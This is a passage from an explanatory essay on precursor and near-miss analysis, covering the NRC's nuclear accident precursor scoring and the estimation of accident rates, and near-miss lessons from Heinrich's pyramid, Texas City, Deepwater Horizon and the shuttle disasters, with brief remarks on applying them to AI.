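The same invented plant also illustrates the second measure. Suppose a generator is broken for 30 days before anyone notices, and no storm comes. If the plant loses offsite power once in 50 years on average, the chance of losing it during those 30 days is about 0.0016. If that had happened, the broken generator would have raised the chance of core damage from 0.00009 to 0.003, an increase of 0.00291. Multiplying this increase by the chance of losing power gives about 5 in 1,000,000, so the fault is a precursor even though nothing happened. If staff had found it within six days, the result would have been just under 1 in 1,000,000. A plant that frequently tests its equipment therefore rightly gets lower scores for the same faults.

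### When one cause disables both generators

The calculation so far assumes that one generator's failure makes the other's no more likely. In practice, the same mechanic may have serviced both, or both may use fuel from the same contaminated tank. Suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from causes that disable both at once. The chance that both fail is then the chance of a shared failure plus the chance of two separate ones:

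0.003 + (0.027 × 0.027) ≈ 0.0037

Multiplying by 0.1 gives a CCDP of about 0.00037, roughly four times the original 0.00009, although neither generator has become less reliable. An unlikely shared cause can contribute more to the risk than all the independent failures combined.

If one generator is already broken, the score depends on what investigators find when they take it apart. If the cause could not have affected the other generator, the score is still 0.003. If the cause is unknown, the second generator's chance of failure rises to about 0.12 and the score to about 0.012. If the second generator has the same defect and would certainly have failed too, only the return of offsite power could prevent core damage, and the score is 0.1.

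In some of the worst precursors, a shared cause disabled equipment and its backups together. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, either of two breakers should have been able to shut the reactor down automatically. In February 1983, both failed on two occasions three days apart because the same type of latch had jammed in each. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin, in 1975, resin beads leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers of all the emergency pumps that were meant to back one another up. The NRC scored Salem at 0.005 and Kewaunee at 0.03.

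### The 2024 results and the ten-year trend

Plant owners issued 165 event reports in 2024. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the first screening eliminated 141, and analysts examined the other 24 as potential precursors. They classified nine events as precursors. NRC inspectors found a tenth, a generator failure at Waterford for which the owner had issued no event report. Six of the ten were faults in emergency generators or their supporting equipment. One of these, at Catawba, was a fault in the controls of a fan that ventilated a generator's room, and it lasted 274 days.

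These ten precursors came from fewer than ten faults, because the NRC counts an event once for every reactor it affects. One generator failure at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania appears twice.

The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history. It found no statistically significant trend within that decade, although a year earlier it had found a significant decline for 2014 to 2023. With about seven events a year, moving the window by one year can easily change the result. The NRC takes the absence of a rising trend as a sign that its oversight remains effective, but it also notes that generator failures have become more common. They accounted for 16 precursors in three years, equalling the record from 1990–1992.

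Two losses of offsite power account for about 65% of the total risk from all 74 precursors. They were the decade's only important precursors, meaning those that scored at least 1 in 10,000. The NRC (1998) reported about five a year above that level in the ten years to 1997. Some of the decline is probably a real improvement, but Sattison warns against reading trends from the older reports because the NRC changed its models and selection criteria so often.

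The number of event reports is an even worse measure of safety. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted 3,861 reports in 1981 and 372 in 2001. He attributes the fall mainly to rule changes that ended required reporting of many minor events. For the same reason, the share of candidates that became precursors rose from 0.42% for 1969–2005 to 3.7% in fiscal year 2013. Compulsory reporting means plants can't choose to withhold reports, but the numbers still depend on which events the regulator requires them to report.

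The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June 2026. A Federal Register notice (2026) published the same day reported that no event at a commercial nuclear power plant in fiscal year 2025 met the criteria for the NRC's annual report to Congress on abnormal occurrences. Significant precursors belong in that report, so there were none that year.

Changes to the NRC's rules could soon make the figures harder to compare. *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (American Nuclear Society) reports that a 2025 presidential order required the agency to revise its oversight of reactors. In 2026 the NRC approved revisions that a law firm's post on LexBlog calls the most substantial since the oversight system began in 2000, including changes to how the agency screens inspection findings. About half of the decade's precursors came from such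 findings, so a new screening method could alter the count even if the plants stayed the same. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC also proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules, which would apply to existing plants.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The most recent significant precursor occurred in 2002 at Davis-Besse, where an earlier event had foreshadowed the Three Mile Island accident. In August 2001, after dangerous cracks turned up at another plant in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor's lid, the NRC asked plant owners about the condition of their tubes. It wanted the plants most at risk to be inspected by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, argued that previous inspections showed the reactor was safe to run for longer, and the NRC let it continue until mid-February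 2002.

When workers finally examined the lid, they found cracked tubes. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through a crack and eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the water inside the reactor. If the lining had burst, the water would have poured out.

The NRC's analysts considered several faults together and scored the episode at 0.006. The lid could have caused a leak, and the plant's defences against leaks were also faulty. Debris could have clogged the system that collects escaped coolant and pumps it back, and the high-pressure pumps might have failed while recirculating it. An inspection finding normally covers one shortcoming at a time, so it might have missed how much worse the faults were in combination.

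FirstEnergy's assurances were false, and the company lacked the evidence on which it claimed to base them, because deposits of boric acid had covered part of the lid in earlier inspections and kept staff from seeing all the tubes. Its own photographs and records from 2000 showed the deposits. In a January 2006 agreement with the US Justice Department, its nuclear subsidiary acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million.

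The NRC's own inspectors at the plant had not found the cavity. This suggests that compulsory reporting deserves less confidence than Sattison places in it, because owners may report every failure they find but miss others that they did not look for.

Because the NRC names plants, anyone can check Davis-Besse's history. It appears seven times on the list of significant precursors, more than any other reactor. The NRC's annual report for 2017 also lists it among nine reactors with at least 15 precursors of any severity since startup. Such a record is a good reason to demand evidence from an owner, but it could not have revealed the corrosion, because six of the seven events had happened by 1985 and involved other equipment.

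Lochbaum doubts the scores make any practical difference, and calls the programme "about as useful as an appendix on a mannequin". In Lochbaum's experience, the plant and the industry have already made or planned every necessary repair by the time analysts finish. The NRC has since become faster, but Lochbaum is probably still right about urgent repairs, which nobody should delay for a calculation. The scores are more useful for comparing events years later and for checking the models that engineers use to predict accidents.

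### What the plant models leave out

The method's main weakness is that anything missing from the plant's model is also missing from the score. If the model contains no path from a certain fault to core damage, an event involving that fault will look harmless, however close the plant came to core damage.

In July 2024, most of the NRC's plant models still did not include fires or floods inside the plant, a large gap given that the fire at Browns Ferry has one of the highest scores on record. The agency added earthquakes to all of the models only in December 2017, and high winds by 2020. When a model lacks a hazard, the analyst looks for other studies of it, some of which date from the mid-1990s, and judges whether the hazard could push the event's score over the threshold. The NRC does not expect the analyst to produce an exact figure.

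Analysts left some events unscored. Sattison lists how many potentially significant events the programme set aside each year because they were impractical to analyze or there was too little information. In 1990 it set aside 53, compared with the 28 precursors it scored. The number set aside had fallen to two by 1996 and to none in 1997, after the NRC had introduced more detailed models.

The NRC replies that the programme is a "partial check" on the accident scenarios its models predict. The programme is partly meant to improve the models, and analysts revise them when an event reveals an omission, such as a shared cause of failure or a repair that a crew could make. Sattison similarly says that events that fit none of a model's paths may show that the model is inadequate. This is a good answer for omissions that a real event has exposed, provided that analysts record the events they cannot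 score, but it does not cover paths to core damage along which nothing has yet gone wrong.

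## Calculating accident risk from precursors

Besides ranking individual events, the NRC's scores can be added together to estimate how often accidents should happen. The simplest version of the estimate is:

accident rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor becomes an accident

If a fleet of reactors has one precursor every ten reactor-years, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, the fleet should have one core-damage accident every 10,000 reactor-years. Real precursors vary in severity, so analysts usually add up their individual scores, the CCDPs, and divide by the exposure:

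accident rate ≈ sum of the CCDPs / reactor-years

*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) also calculates how uncertain the result is. It treats the number of precursors as random, like the number of calls reaching a switchboard in an hour, and each score as an independent random number between zero and one.

The NRC's first study used this method. According to Sattison, the 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 implied 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. The 58 precursors from 1980 and 1981 implied 0.16 per 1,000. The later precursors were less severe, though no rarer, and the NRC attributed the lower severity partly to more reliable systems and extra protective features. The NRC could not have detected this improvement from two years without an accident.

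### Counting the same risk twice

The sum can easily come out too high. In a hypothetical fleet, each plant has one backup generator, which is out of order 3% of the time. Over 5,000 reactor-years the plants lose offsite power 100 times, and the core is damaged whenever this happens while the generator is out of order. The expected number of accidents is three. If exactly three occur, and an analyst scores each of them as 1 and each of the 97 safe events as 0.03, the scores add up to 5.91, almost twice the expected number. The total is too high because the analyst has counted the chance that the safe events could have ended in damage but ignored the chance that the accidents could have ended safely. Scoring all 100 events as 0.03 gives the correct total of three.

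The NRC's score of 1 for Three Mile Island causes the same error. Wheatley and colleagues point out that the stuck valve could have closed. In their estimate for the whole US record, that accident alone contributes 2.3 core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, and all other precursors together contribute 2.5.

Scoring broken equipment as well as starting events creates another overlap. The generators in the imaginary fleet are out of order for a total of 150 reactor-years. Each reactor loses power once every 50 years on average, so an analyst who scores these faults should expect about three accidents from them. The scores for the 100 power losses already include these three accidents, so adding the two sets of scores doubles the estimate. The analyst should use only one set for each path to an accident.

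The NRC's first study also used some data twice. Sattison explains that its analysts calculated the failure probabilities from the same operating record that supplied the precursors. An unlucky run of pump failures would therefore have both added precursors and raised the score of every event in which a pump might have failed.

### Linked events and missing events

The standard calculation assumes that precursors occur independently. If 100 occur independently, the random variation in their number is about 10%. But if they come from 25 storms that each affect four plants, the variation is about 20%. The best estimate stays the same, but analysts should have less confidence in it.

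Weaknesses that run through a whole plant are more troublesome because they can make the scores too low. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2021) say in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* that plant models typically omit causes such as bad procedures or a poor safety culture, which can disable several different systems at once. Their own models include these causes and assume that they account for between 0.02% and 2% of failures, a hundredfold range that shows how little is known about them.

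Screening removes events from the sum, and the size of the resulting error depends on why they were removed. Leaving out only very low-scoring events distorts the number of precursors much more than the estimated accident rate. In 1987 the NRC began leaving events that scored below 1 in 1,000,000 out of its main results. This threshold would remove 53 of the 145 precursors that Sattison lists for 1984 to 1986, but no more than about 0.1% of the total risk, because a few severe events make up most of the sum.

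Events that analysts cannot score are a bigger problem, since some of them may be severe. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that its plant models did not capture 30% of the non-negligible precursors between 2000 and 2010. Leaving such events out makes the estimate too low by an unknown amount.

Risk analysts including Roger Cooke, Vicki Bier and Mohammad Modarres have proposed formulas intended to reduce errors of this kind. In *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, Bier and Yi (1995) compared several of them in a simulation. Simulation is a useful test because the researcher sets the true accident rate and can check which formula comes closest to it. However, no formula can recover the severity of an event that nobody could score.

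### Why near misses alone say little about the accident rate

Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance that a precursor becomes an accident without waiting for accidents. Pumps and generators fail often enough in tests and ordinary use for engineers to measure their failure rates, which they then combine in an event tree. An analyst who has only a list of near misses would have to estimate everything from that list.

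The analyst begins with flat priors, treating every possible precursor rate as equally plausible, and likewise every chance from 0 to 1 that a precursor becomes an accident. Then k near misses and no accidents occur in a period of length T. Bayes's rule gives these averages:

expected precursor rate = (k + 1) / T

expected chance that a precursor becomes an accident = 1 / (k + 2)

expected accident rate = (k + 1) / T × 1 / (k + 2)

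The expected accident rate is 0.92/T with 10 near misses and 0.99/T with 100, so ten times as many near misses raise the estimate by only 8%. An analyst who ignored near misses and used a flat prior for the accident rate would get 1/T.

Now suppose that engineers have tested the barriers separately and know that a precursor has a 0.001 chance of becoming an accident. The estimate is then about 0.011/T after ten near misses and about 0.10/T after 100, a ninefold difference.

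In practice, engineers' knowledge of the barriers lies between these extremes. The analyst in the last column below also starts with an estimate of 0.001, but gives it only as much weight as 1,000 earlier precursors and revises it as the record grows.

| Near misses, with no accident | Chance learned only from this record | Chance known to be 0.001 | Chance first estimated at 0.001, then revised |
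|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50/T | 0.001/T | 0.001/T |
| 10 | 0.92/T | 0.011/T | 0.011/T |
| 100 | 0.99/T | 0.10/T | 0.09/T |
| 1,000 | 1.00/T | 1.0/T | 0.50/T |
| 10,000 | 1.00/T | 10/T | 0.91/T |

The outside estimate matters most while the record is short. After 10,000 near misses without an accident, an analyst should doubt that each had a 0.001 chance of becoming one, because the probability of such a run would be only about 1 in 22,000.

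The estimates in the second column barely change because every near miss is evidence both for and against a high accident risk. If a driver has gone through 100 red lights without a crash, a worried passenger sees 100 occasions on which someone might have died, while the driver concludes that looking carefully both ways is enough. Neither can refute the other from the list of crossings alone. To make progress, they need other evidence, such as a count of the cars on the other road or a test of how well the driver can see them.

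Near misses can still be used to compare risks when nobody knows the chance of an accident. If the driver starts going through twice as many red lights, on the same roads and with the same care, the risk doubles, whatever it was before. The comparison fails if the barriers change between the two periods, or if people become better at noticing near misses. AI developers change their models and safeguards often, so they should be especially careful about inferring a trend in risk from near-miss counts.

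### What the ETH Zurich studies found

Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, have tried to apply precursor analysis to nuclear plants worldwide. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* describes their open collection of 1,250 events. Experts recorded each event's origin, chain of failures, contributing factors and other details.

Scoring all these events with each plant's own model would be impractical. The model for Leibstadt, a Swiss plant, has more than 200 starting events and over 10,000 pages of documentation. Ayoub and colleagues therefore built two simpler models, one for pressurized water reactors and one for boiling water reactors, the two main designs. Analysts switch systems on or off to match a particular plant and aim for a score accurate to within about a factor of ten. For a boiling water reactor that loses offsite power while one of its two generators has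 failed, the average score is 1.3 in 1,000. Ayoub and colleagues planned to score about 1,000 events this way.

Ayoub and colleagues tested the models by comparing the overall core damage rates with published ones. For pressurized water reactors, the model gives 3.9 per 100,000 reactor-years, a good match for published figures from 2 to 5.7. For boiling water reactors, it gives 2.9, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.3, but two of the three published figures fall below that range, at 0.45 and 1.1. They describe the agreement as very good, which is too generous for boiling water reactors. The published figures also come from models, so the comparison cannot test the assumptions that all the models share.

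Before these models were ready, Wheatley and colleagues made rough estimates for four regions. The table gives core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years and shows separately how much the major disasters contributed.

| Region | Reactor-years | Other precursors | Major disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, whole record | 4,300 | 2.5 | 2.3 (Three Mile Island) |
| United States, from 1980 | 3,440 | 0.6 | None |
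| Northern and western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 | None |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 1.4 | 12.1 (2011 Fukushima events) |
| Eastern Europe, former Soviet Union | 2,300 | 4.8 | 4.3 (Chernobyl) |

The American figures are the most reliable because they use the NRC's scores, which estimate the chance that a precursor becomes an accident. For the other regions, Wheatley and colleagues inferred each event's score from its level on the International Nuclear Event Scale, a public severity rating, and they call the results very imprecise. Comparisons involving those regions are therefore especially weak.

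Wheatley and colleagues conclude that the estimated US rate fell roughly a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, and that precursors support the plant models' figures of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Improvements after the accident make a large fall plausible, but its exact size may partly reflect the changes in the NRC's methods that Sattison warned about.

Actual accidents provide a rough check. Five reactors have suffered core damage in about 15,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, or 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 10. With so few accidents, the rate depends heavily on which ones are counted and how. Three of the five reactors were at Fukushima, where one earthquake and tsunami struck them all. Counting them as a single accident reduces the rate to 2 per 10,000, and also leaving out Chernobyl, whose reactor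 was very different, reduces it to 1.3.

Studies of financial losses were less reassuring. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared the predictions of plant models with 99 events from 1952 to 2009 and found that the models underestimated the frequency of events costing more than a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. This does not necessarily contradict the later support for the models' core damage figures, because the losses included property damage and lost production, which can be expensive even if the core is unharmed. Many of the events also predated the improvements that followed Three Mile Island.

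*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) found that the rate of events costing over $20 million dropped after Chernobyl and then stayed roughly stable at 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year, or about one a year worldwide. A "dragon king" is an extremely large event with different origins from smaller events. If the worst nuclear accidents are dragon kings, a curve fitted to ordinary events will underestimate them, and adding up familiar precursors could miss them too.

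Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, used 216 events to estimate a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. If the rate is constant, such an accident would happen once every 87 to 216 years on average. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, used the larger database and the simplified models. They attribute 95% of the risk to exogenous factors, those from outside the system, and calculate that new designs addressing these factors could reduce accidents on Fukushima's scale to about one every 300 years across the worldwide fleet. This figure is a forecast for improved reactors, so it can't be tested against today's accident record.

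Discussing their results in a University of Sussex statement, Sovacool warned that catastrophic accidents "are not relics of the past", while Sornette emphasized that nuclear power could improve. *Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2024) criticizes reliance on calculated core damage risks more generally, arguing that the models have done poorly at predicting the accidents that have occurred. It says analysts should also quantify the financial and social consequences of accidents.

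### When a catastrophe would leave no observers

The calculations so far assume that someone would survive to record an accident. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this assumption biases estimates of the worst natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. If a disaster kills all observers, nobody can find it in their own past, so on this view a record without one is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

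Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, illustrates the effect with a simple model. Imagine 1,000 planets with intelligent life. In a certain period, half of them have an enormous eruption, which the inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving. Afterwards there are observers on 550 planets: the 500 that had no eruption and 50 where the inhabitants survived one. Only 1 in 11 of these planets has an eruption in its past, although the true chance was 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high. In general, if P is the chance of an eruption and Q is the chance of surviving it, the true chance exceeds the apparent one by this factor:

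(1 − P + PQ) / Q

If Q is zero, survivors never find an eruption in their past, however common eruptions are.

This effect also applies to near misses. A survived eruption is a near miss of extinction, and the model implies that survivors will see too few such eruptions. But the effect shrinks quickly for events that are easier to survive. If eruptions are just as common but the chance of survival is 90%, the factor falls from 5.5 to 1.06, and at 99.9% it is 1.0005. Counts of remote precursors, which need several more failures to cause a catastrophe, are therefore almost unaffected.

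Survivors will always find that every near miss with extinction ended safely, even if survival was very unlikely. If the argument is right, they can learn little from those outcomes about the chance that the next near miss will kill them, so they have even more reason to estimate that chance from separate evidence about the barriers.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no such bias. Suppose that people know each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone, look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. Using the simple model, they might multiply the observed frequency of 1 in 11 by 5.5, which gives 1 in 2. But if the true chance were 1 in 2 per period, they would have had about a 0.1% chance of surviving all 11 periods, compared with 39% if it were 1 in 11. Their survival is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this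 evidence exactly cancels the supposed bias, so the observed frequency remains a good guide if the record is long enough.

Thomas supports this with the example of Jill, a Martian who was never in danger from Earth's volcanoes. Jill can estimate the eruption rate from Earth's history in the ordinary way. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same history, so Thomas sees no reason for Jack to reach a different answer. The answer depends on whether people may treat their own survival as evidence or must take it for granted. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, but the comparison with Jill makes a 5.5-fold correction hard to defend.

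Thomas's argument depends on Jack knowing how deadly eruptions are. If Jack must learn that from the same record, he again can't tell whether he survived because eruptions are rare or because they are less deadly than people feared. A long clean record is still evidence against frequent fatal eruptions.

The online forum discussion *nuclear war anthropics* considers whether observer selection could explain why the Cold War's near misses never led to a nuclear exchange. One participant pointed out that most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors. If the near misses had been very dangerous, many of the possible histories with observers would therefore include a nuclear war, and selection alone would not explain why ours has none. Another replied that a devastated world would have fewer people with time to discuss such questions. Many possible AI disasters would also leave plenty of people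 to record them, and for those the dispute makes little difference.

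## When minor incidents foreshadow major accidents

A nuclear analyst can explain why a broken generator matters, because the plant's event tree shows how it could lead to core damage. Most workplaces have no event tree, and their managers often count minor injuries and near misses instead, assuming that small and large accidents have the same causes and that fewer of one will mean fewer of the other. This assumption, which comes largely from a book published in 1931, is only partly true.

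### Heinrich's ratio

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), H. W. Heinrich, who worked in the insurance industry, estimated that of every 330 accidents at work, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Most employers then paid attention only to the serious accidents, but Heinrich urged them to investigate all of them.

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) describes an unsuccessful search for the research behind them. Even the people who revised Heinrich's book for its fifth edition had only the earlier editions to work from. Heinrich's account of the evidence also changed. The first three editions mention "a most interesting and absorbing study", while the fourth, published 28 years after the first, describes a study of more than 5,000 cases. In 1931 Heinrich wrote that all 330 accidents had the same cause. Later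 editions dropped this claim, and from the third edition on, they described the 330 as accidents of the same kind involving the same person. Manuele doubts that such data ever existed. At Heinrich's ratio, 5,000 cases would include more than 4,500 in which nobody was hurt, and companies rarely kept files on those.

The term "major injury" has caused further confusion. Heinrich meant any injury that an employer reported to an insurer or a state compensation official, and most of these were not even fractures. A manager who takes the term to mean a death may expect 300 near misses for every death, a ratio Heinrich never proposed.

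Later studies produced very different ratios. Frank Bird studied 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found 600 harmless incidents for each serious injury. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) gives British figures ranging from 48 no-injury events per reportable injury in food manufacturing to 3,569 in construction. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* (Bracco and Ivaldi, 2023) reports that managers still widely use Heinrich's pyramid and that companies include it in training materials.

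The number 300 also appears in work on AI policy. Wei and Heim argue for reporting AI near misses and cite an estimate that near misses occur "up to 300 times as often as harm events", which they take from a 2001 review of patient safety by Shojania and colleagues. The estimate probably goes back to Heinrich, whose ratio is familiar in medicine. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of Indian guidelines for intensive care, repeats the ratio but points out that this so-called law was only an estimate.

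If the 300-to-one ratio comes from Heinrich, its meaning has changed. Heinrich reported 300 harmless accidents for every 30 injuries, which is ten to one, and the ratio is 300 to one only if the minor injuries are left out. Wei and Heim also cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm, or between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one. Nobody has measured the ratio for AI, and it probably differs between chatbots and agents that control machinery.

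### Do small and large accidents share causes?

Heinrich's claim that minor and severe accidents share causes could be true even if his ratio between them is wrong. In *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, Wright (2002) argues that many supposed tests of this claim compared how often the two kinds of accident happened, when they should have compared their causes.

Wright's own test used 240 incidents at one British railway company. Some had killed or injured people, some had caused damage and some were near misses. Wright coded the causes of each incident from a list of 21 factors. Only three factors differed significantly between the levels of severity: training, procedures, and errors from a lack of knowledge. This supports Heinrich only weakly, because Wright assigned 750 codes, an average of about 12 for each factor at each level of severity, so the test could easily have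 missed modest differences.

Other transport studies also suggest that near misses and accidents share causes. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) examined Dutch trains that had passed signals at danger and found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) found partial support for the hypothesis in 16 serious incidents from French aviation.

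These researchers compared similar events. When a train passes a red signal, whether it causes a collision may depend only on whether another train is in the way. The common-cause idea does much worse for a mixture of hazards. According to the 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, handling materials caused 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity caused 13% of the deaths and permanent total disabilities but hardly any temporary ones. A company that concentrated on its most common injuries would have bought lifting equipment and neglected electrical hazards.

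In a study of chemical plants included in Wright's review, Tinline and a co-author found little or no correlation between leaks and injuries that kept people off work. The safety researcher Andrew Hale found a likely reason at a Dutch plant, where almost all such injuries happened during activities like walking around or using the stairs.

National statistics give mixed results. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used data from more than 25,000 mining establishments. The triangle appeared when they measured severity by days lost, but not when they used the mining regulator's categories, as they explain in ISHN's *The safety triangle*. Rebbitt cites research on American construction in which lower injury rates went with higher death rates. Underreporting could produce that pattern, since an employer can hide a sprained wrist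 much more easily than a death.

Hale proposes a separate pyramid for each type of event, such as one for falls and another for chemical leaks. On this view, a small leak can foreshadow a large one, but a fall on the stairs can't foreshadow a leak. Even Manuele, who calls Heinrich's conclusions myths, accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones if they involve a high-energy source, such as live electrical equipment.

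### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

Before its major accident on 23 March 2005, BP's refinery in Texas City had been tracking the wrong kind of minor incident. That day, workers restarting a processing unit overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed into an old vent system and escaped into the open air. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The refinery's recorded injury rate in 2004 was well below the industry average, although three workers died there that year. After the explosion, BP appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

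The tower's earlier startups were better evidence of danger than the injury rate. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that most of the startups in the previous five years had involved abnormally high pressures or liquid levels. BP had not investigated these startups as near misses, and they had not affected the injury rate because they had injured no one.

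Five years later, on 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by the contractor Transocean. The explosion killed 11 people and began the largest marine oil spill in US history. Company managers were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss work.

Another Transocean rig had come close to the same accident four months earlier. In December 2009, the crew of the Sedco 711 in the North Sea were replacing the drilling mud in a well with seawater, which is lighter and holds back less pressure. A test had shown that the well was sealed, so they were not watching closely for oil or gas. Then a barrier in the well failed and fluid surged up onto the rig, but the crew managed to shut the well.

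Transocean prepared a presentation about the incident and sent an advisory to some of its North Sea rigs. The presidential commission that investigated the Gulf disaster reported that neither reached the Deepwater Horizon. Its crew were also replacing mud with seawater when they lost control of the well. They had wrongly concluded from a pressure test that the well was sealed.

The advisory might not have saved the crew. BP's investigators, whom Manuele quotes, attributed the accident to a series of linked failures rather than "any single action or inaction". Still, the advisory would have warned the crew to keep watching the well even after a successful test. Transocean already had this warning, just as United Airlines had one before the Dulles crash in 1974.

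### Counting leaks instead of falls

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board called for indicators that would track the danger of explosions and toxic releases directly. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, published them in April 2010 as Recommended Practice 754, or API RP 754. It is built around the loss of primary containment, meaning the escape of material from the pipes and vessels that should hold it. The events at Texas City would fit its four tiers roughly as follows:

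| Tier | What companies count | Example from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, or of large quantities | The 2005 explosion |
| 2 | Releases that are smaller or do less harm | A lesser escape of vapour from the vent system |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a vessel outside its safe limits | Too much liquid in the tower during an earlier startup |
| 4 | Weaknesses in maintenance, training and other routine safety work | Faulty level instruments that nobody had repaired |

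If a worker breaks a leg on the stairs, the injury doesn't count in any tier, because the fall released nothing. The company should still record the injury elsewhere, but it no longer affects the measure of explosion risk.

Under the standard, companies should publish their results for the top two tiers. For the other two, each site chooses indicators that suit its own equipment, so they are better for tracking one site over time than for comparing companies. As a result, outsiders have the least information about minor warnings, which are the most common.

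### Why people mistake near misses for successes

A company can count the right events and still draw the wrong lesson from them. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), asked students, NASA staff and space contractors to judge the manager of a fictional unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Each participant read one of three endings:

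- The mission succeeded without trouble.
- The flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position.
- The flaw caused the same problem, and the spacecraft was lost because the sun was in an unfavourable position.

The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, but participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the loss.

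In another of their experiments, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. Survival can be evidence that a danger is small, but the researchers had told participants the chance of damage, so the earlier escapes should not have changed their estimate.

How people describe a near miss also affects what they do next. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin tested decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water drilling. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. A log entry that reads "no damage" therefore encourages the first interpretation, which leads to more risk-taking.

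Hypothetical choices may not reflect how experienced staff behave at work, but airline records show a similar pattern. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007 in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). Airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses with clear signs of danger, but not after other near misses.

### Challenger and Columbia

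NASA twice made this mistake with its space shuttles. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, and engineers found after several flights that hot gas had damaged them. In one case the gas had burned a ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and NASA took this to mean that the seal had a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the Challenger disaster, objected that the rings were not supposed to burn at all, so the damage showed that the design had already failed.

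On 28 January 1986, a cold day, a booster joint leaked and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. The commission that investigated the accident found that O-rings had been damaged on all four of the earlier flights with the coldest joints, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. Engineers and managers had discussed temperature the night before the launch, but they had looked mainly at the flights with damage. The link between cold and damage was much clearer once investigators included the flights without damage.

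The safe return of those seven flights with damaged seals should have given NASA little comfort. If damaged seals had a 1 in 20 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, all seven would still have returned safely about 70% of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70).

Columbia's problem was insulating foam that broke off the external fuel tank. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow debris to strike it, but foam broke off on most flights, and managers came to see the damage as a maintenance issue. In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster, and NASA kept flying. The following January, foam from the same area of the tank made a hole in Columbia's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, and again all seven people aboard died. The safety magazine SHP quotes the investigation board's conclusion that NASA "did not learn from its previous mistakes".

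The shuttle had many known weaknesses, and NASA could not have grounded it for every one. But the burned seals and the falling foam both violated NASA's own design rules. An organisation that tolerates such a violation needs better evidence of safety than the absence of deaths so far.

### Three questions to ask about an incident

These cases suggest a simple test for deciding whether a minor incident foreshadows a catastrophe:

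- Does the event lie on a path to the catastrophe?
- Which barriers failed, and which remained?
- Was it luck or design that stopped the event from going further?

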